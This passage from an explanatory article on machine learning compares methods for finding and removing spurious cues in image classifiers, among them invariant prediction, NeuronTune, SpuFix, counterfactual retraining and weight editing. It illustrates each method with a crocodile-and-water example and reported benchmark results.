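The vote over random subsets keeps a neuron that responds to a cue as common as the water in the crocodile photographs. To identify that neuron as spurious, a researcher needs either photographs in which crocodiles and water appear separately or a person who knows that water isn't part of a crocodile.

### Comparing environments

A cause should keep its relation to an outcome when other conditions change, while a mere correlate may not. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, use this difference to search for causes. Their method needs data from at least two environments, which could be photographs from a river and from a zoo. For each possible set of variables $S$, it tests whether the outcome $Y$ depends on those variables in the same way in any two environments $e$ and $e'$:

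$$P(Y^e \mid X_S^e) = P(Y^{e'} \mid X_S^{e'})$$

The method returns only the variables that belong to every set that passes. If the set of true causes passes, every returned variable is a true cause.

An earlier version, *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), gives an example from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied clearly more in the experiments than in ordinary observations, so the empty set of causes failed. Once the analysis accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing that gene passed.

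In an invented example, the outcome is each photograph's true label, "crocodile" or "other". A river collection of 1,000 photographs has 600 crocodiles, and a zoo collection of 1,000 has 300. Water appears with 540 of the crocodiles and 80 of the other objects at the river, and with 60 of the crocodiles and 140 of the other objects at the zoo. An idealised neuron for scales fires on every crocodile and nothing else. For each set of neurons, the table shows the share of crocodiles among the photographs that activate every neuron in the set.

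| Neurons in the set | River | Zoo | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 30% | no |
| water | 87% | 30% | no |
| scales | 100% | 100% | yes |
| scales and water | 100% | 100% | yes |

Only the scales neuron belongs to both sets that pass, so the method reports scales and leaves out water.

Suppose we split the river photographs at random into two halves and treat these as the environments. The percentages in each row are then about the same in both halves, so all four sets pass. The empty set is one of them, so the method reports no neurons. Peters and colleagues note that identical environments leave many sets of variables equally plausible. The vote, by contrast, would keep the water neuron on the same photographs.

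The method also returns no neurons if the cue is equally correlated with the object in every environment. Suppose water appears with every crocodile and with nothing else, both at the river and at the zoo. The set containing only the water neuron passes, and so does the set containing only the scales neuron, but the two sets have no neuron in common. A simpler rule that keeps every neuron selected in both environments would wrongly keep the water neuron.

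Even environments that differ may not be enough. If crocodiles made up 60% of both collections, the empty set would pass even though the relation between water and the label had changed. This problem can arise when image collections contain equal numbers of photographs per class.

Peters and colleagues don't need to know what changed between the environments, but they assume that the change didn't act directly on the outcome. If the zoo's labellers counted toy crocodiles as crocodiles and the river's labellers didn't, that would break this assumption, and even the relation between scales and the label would change. Their main analysis also assumes that no hidden variable influences the outcome.

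A real class circuit is harder to test than this example. The 2,048 final neurons of ResNet-101 form $2^{2048}$ sets, far too many to check. The five leading neurons form only 32 sets, but Peters and colleagues warn that a set may fail the test because it leaves out some of the causes. So a neuron that fails when tested alone isn't necessarily spurious. A teeth neuron, for example, could fail because crocodiles keep their mouths shut more often at the zoo.

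The outcome also has to be the true label and not the crocodile score, which the water neuron really does raise.

### Choosing which photographs to replace

A researcher who suspects that water is the common cue can make a simpler comparison by replacing the river photographs with photographs of crocodiles on dry land and repeating the vote. Anani and colleagues' guarantee covers edits of any kind, but only one edit at the default settings, while a deliberate test can make many more.

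In the constructed example, the water neuron scores 1 on 45 of the 50 photographs, and the cutoff is 0.4. Replacing 18 of those 45 with photographs of crocodiles on land lowers the neuron's inclusion probability just below 0.95, so the vote abstains. If all 45 are replaced, the rule never selects the neuron. The teeth neuron stays in the circuit if the crocodiles on land show their teeth as often as those in the water.

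The new photographs have their own cues. If most of them show sand, a sand neuron may enter the new circuit. Keeping only the neurons that pass in both circuits removes the water and sand neurons, but not neurons for a cue that both sets of photographs share, such as bright sunlight.

Chosen edits can also remove a semantic neuron. Switching to photographs of crocodiles with closed mouths would remove the teeth neuron, just as switching to photographs of crocodiles on dry land removes the water neuron. The test shows only that a neuron depends on whatever the edits changed. To conclude that the neuron is spurious, the researcher must know that the edits changed the surroundings and left the visible parts of the crocodile much the same.

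### Comparing right and wrong answers

Both comparisons need photographs from different conditions. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) instead looks for exceptions among the photographs a classifier gets wrong. One of its test datasets, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds, and most birds in the training images appear on the matching background. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds form four groups. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it classifies worst, is only 72.6%.

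Their method starts with a trained classifier and labelled images that it hasn't seen in training. It needs the class labels but no labels for the backgrounds. For each class $k$ and each final neuron $j$, it compares the median size of the activation on wrongly and correctly classified images:

$$\delta_j^k = \operatorname{med}_{\text{wrong}} |\phi_j(x)| - \operatorname{med}_{\text{correct}} |\phi_j(x)|$$

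A positive score means that the neuron is typically more active when the classifier is wrong, and the method flags that neuron.

The score for the crocodile class would not flag the water neuron. Suppose the classifier mislabels all five crocodiles on dry land and two of the 45 in water. The neuron's median activation is then 0 on the errors and 1 on the correct images, so the score is −1. Zheng and colleagues interpret a negative score as evidence that the neuron is relevant to the class.

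The method can flag the water neuron only through another class. Suppose the classifier mislabels eight of 50 photographs of Komodo dragons, and water appears in six of those eight but in only two of the 42 it labels correctly. The medians are then 1 for the mislabeled photographs and 0 for the correct ones, so the score is 1. The method therefore adds the water neuron to its single list of flagged neurons from all classes.

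It then sets every neuron on the list to zero and retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each class, so that this layer learns new weights for the other neurons. The method repeats the scoring and retraining, and keeps the version in which the scores $\delta_j^k$ have the largest total size.

Zheng and colleagues justify the score with a simplified linear model. They assume that the spurious cue usually agrees with the label but sometimes contradicts it, and that the cue is less noisy than the core features. Under these assumptions, a positive score identifies neurons that still push the prediction towards the wrong class when the cue contradicts the label. They caution that in real networks a flagged neuron may respond to a mixture of core and spurious features.

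The method also assumes that a neuron flagged for one class can't be a core neuron for another. This is questionable for ImageNet, where removing the bird neuron because it was flagged for the crocodile class could make the network worse at recognising house finches. The method's image tests covered at most nine broad classes, where such conflicts are less likely.

The table compares the method with three others on Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA contains celebrity portraits; the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious cue. BAM gives more weight to training images that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. DFR retrains the last layer using group labels on the validation images.

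| Method | Uses group labels? | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 72.6% | 97.3% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| BAM | no | 89.1% | 91.4% | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| NeuronTune | no | 92.2% | 94.4% | 83.1% | 92.0% |
| DFR | yes | 92.4% | 94.9% | 87.0% | 92.6% |

Some of the gain comes from balancing the classes. The same retraining with no neurons set to zero reached 82.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds, which accounts for about half of the total improvement. On CelebA it reached only 53.9%, so most of the improvement there came from removing neurons.

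Weakening the flagged neurons without zeroing them didn't help. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 73.0% with the neurons at full strength, 71.5% with their activations multiplied by 0.2, and 87.3% with their activations set to zero. The last layer can undo the scaling by making its weights on those neurons five times larger.

### When a cue causes few errors

Because this method identifies cues from the classifier's errors, it can't flag the water neuron if no photograph shows a different animal in water and the classifier never makes the corresponding mistake. When Zheng and colleagues used the training images to find the neurons, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.2% to 78.0% on Waterbirds and from 83.1% to 58.5% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a text dataset, it fell to 42.0%, below the 67.9% of ordinary training. They suggest that the models had memorised patterns in the training data.

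Using medians adds another limit. If a cue is active in nine of a class's 20 errors and absent from the other 11, its median activation on those errors is zero, so it may be responsible for almost half of the mistakes without being flagged through that class.

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) find exceptions without relying directly on errors. Their method averages the final activations of each class and looks for images that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. It treats these images as a minority group, such as waterbirds on land, and estimates what the class average would be if the minority and majority were equally large. It then learns a transformation that moves the images towards this balanced average and retrains the classifier.

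On chest X-rays, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.9%. It skips classes in which it finds no minority group.

Their proof also requires the cue to be strong enough that $(2\rho-1)^2B^4 > 1$, where $\rho$ is the share of images in which the cue agrees with the class and $B$ is the cue's strength relative to the core feature. A cue that agrees in 95% of the images needs to be about 1.05 times as strong as the core feature, while one that agrees in 60% needs to be about 2.24 times as strong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases may limit their method.

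### Removing a labelled cue

People can also tell the classifier which features to stop using. SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, starts from the spurious directions that their labellers identified, such as the one for hummingbird feeders. It subtracts each direction's contribution $\alpha_l$ from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

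Here $S_k$ is the set of spurious directions for class $k$. If a feeder adds three points to the hummingbird score, SpuFix removes those three points. It does not change negative contributions, because they have a different meaning. SpuFix does not require retraining the network.

Removing a direction also tests its human label. If the direction carries the feeder cue, removing it should lower the hummingbird score for photographs of feeders alone. On Spurious ImageNet, which contains photographs of cues without their objects, SpuFix raised the adversarially trained ResNet-50's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763, so the network got better at telling real objects from their cues. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%.

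Neuhaus and colleagues note that some of the lost accuracy came from cropped test images that no longer showed the object. The original network had used the surroundings to classify these images correctly.

The AUC gain probably overstates how much SpuFix would help on newly collected photographs, because most photographs in Spurious ImageNet have large values of $\alpha_l$ by design, and SpuFix removes exactly that contribution. The result shows that the correction works on the cues it was built for, but an auditor would also want to test it on photographs collected without using $\alpha_l$.

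To apply SpuFix to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues search its final layer for the direction that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ across the class's training images. This needs no new human labels, but the gains are much smaller. Mean AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L, from 0.882 to 0.907 for VOLO-D5 and from 0.921 to 0.927 for BEiT-L, with no visible loss of accuracy.

These models had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain their smaller gains. SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect AUC for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, 21% for VOLO-D5 and only 8% for the other two. The matched directions may capture only part of how these networks represent the cues.

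SpuFix also works poorly on the most common cues, because it measures a contribution relative to the class average. Suppose a direction consists of one neuron that adds one point to the score whenever its cue is present. If the cue appears in 15% of the class's photographs, the average contribution is 0.15, and SpuFix removes 0.85 points from a photograph that shows the cue. If the cue is water and appears in 90% of the photographs, the average is 0.9, and SpuFix removes only 0.1 points, so even a photograph of an empty river keeps the other 0.9.

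### Retraining on counterfactual images

If a collection has no photographs of crocodiles on land, an image generator can make some. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, let the classifier's own weaknesses determine which ones. (A Clever Hans strategy reaches the right answer through a spurious cue. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.)

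For each photograph, a generator makes an altered version that the classifier assigns to a different class. A teacher checks whether the feature that defines the class has changed. Suppose the generator removes the water from the river but leaves the crocodile intact, and the classifier now predicts "otter". The teacher rejects that prediction, and the image is added to the training data with the label "crocodile". Retraining on such images should make the classifier rely less on the water. The procedure can then be repeated with the retrained classifier.

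Bender and colleagues tested this with 1,000 images on each of four datasets with a strong spurious correlation, and on a fifth dataset of rat ovary tissue. In the tissue images, the class depends on the cells around each follicle, but larger follicles usually belong to one class. They measured average group accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies for each of two classes with and without the cue. It rose from 65.9% to 83.9% on the tissue images and from 51.3% to 79.6% on portraits in which a copyright tag was correlated with smiling. On scans from several hospitals, it rose from 55.3% to 78.7%, but a competing method reached 81.3%.

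The method worked even when the cue and the class always appeared together, because the generator could separate them. Methods that give more weight to exceptions can't be used in that case, since there are none.

But the correction depends on the teacher and the generator. When the teacher answered at random, the accuracy of a classifier for simple images of squares fell to chance. Accuracy on the hospital scans fell from 55.3% to 48.4% with one weaker generator and to 50.8% with another. In most experiments, Bender and colleagues used as the teacher a second network trained on data without the added correlation. An auditor will rarely have such a network. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but only on the squares, where it is easy to see which feature has changed.

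### Editing the weights

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, change the network's weights directly. They start with an image that contains the cue and a cleaned copy without it. They choose the layer that appears most responsible for the difference between the network's two answers, and change its weight matrix $W$ so that the image with the cue produces the same activations as the cleaned copy:

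$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

Here $k^*$ is the layer's input for the image with the cue, and $\Lambda$ is the correction that the method calculates. The matrix $C$ summarises the layer's other inputs and helps limit the effect on them. The method can also correct other layers in the same way.

To test the edit, Yang and colleagues added a pattern to many training images of one class, then measured accuracy on that class with and without the pattern. A large gap means the network relies on the pattern. The table shows their ImageNet results. P-ClArC is an older method that removes the signal of an unwanted feature from the activations.

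| Correction | Cleaned images used | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with it | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81.3% | 91.7% | 69.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20 | 64.6% | 75.0% | 68.2% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 8.3% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| Editing | 1 | 81.7% | 85.8% | 67.5% |
| Editing | 20 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 68.9% |

P-ClArC nearly closed the gap, but only because the network stopped recognising the class in either case. Fine-tuning lowered both accuracies and left the gap unchanged. Such damage barely shows in overall accuracy, since a fall of 73 points in one of 1,000 classes lowers it by less than 0.1 points. In the experiments by Bender and colleagues, however, P-ClArC improved average group accuracy on all five datasets.

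Yang and colleagues also edited a skin lesion classifier that relied on coloured patches in photographs of benign lesions. They made cleaned copies of the photographs by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Editing the classifier reduced the gap in accuracy between images with and without patches from 26 percentage points to 1.5, almost entirely by lowering accuracy on images with patches from 87.5% to 62.5%. Accuracy on images without patches stayed at about 61%. The classifier had largely stopped using the patches but hadn't become better at recognising lesions.

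### Requirements and blind spots

| Method | Data and labels needed | Cue it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | Class labels in at least two environments | One with the same relation to the label everywhere |
| Chosen replacements | Photographs of the object with and without a suspected cue | One that nobody suspects, or that both sets share |
| NeuronTune | Class labels on new images, including some errors | One active in fewer than half of each class's errors |
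| Balanced class averages (Li and colleagues) | Class labels and some images that break the correlation | A weak cue, or one without exceptions |
| SpuFix | Human labels for spurious directions | One without a label, or one present in nearly every image |
| Counterfactual retraining | Class labels, an image generator and a reliable teacher | One that the generator can't change or the teacher can't judge |
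| Weight editing | At least one image with the cue and a cleaned copy | One for which nobody has made a cleaned copy |
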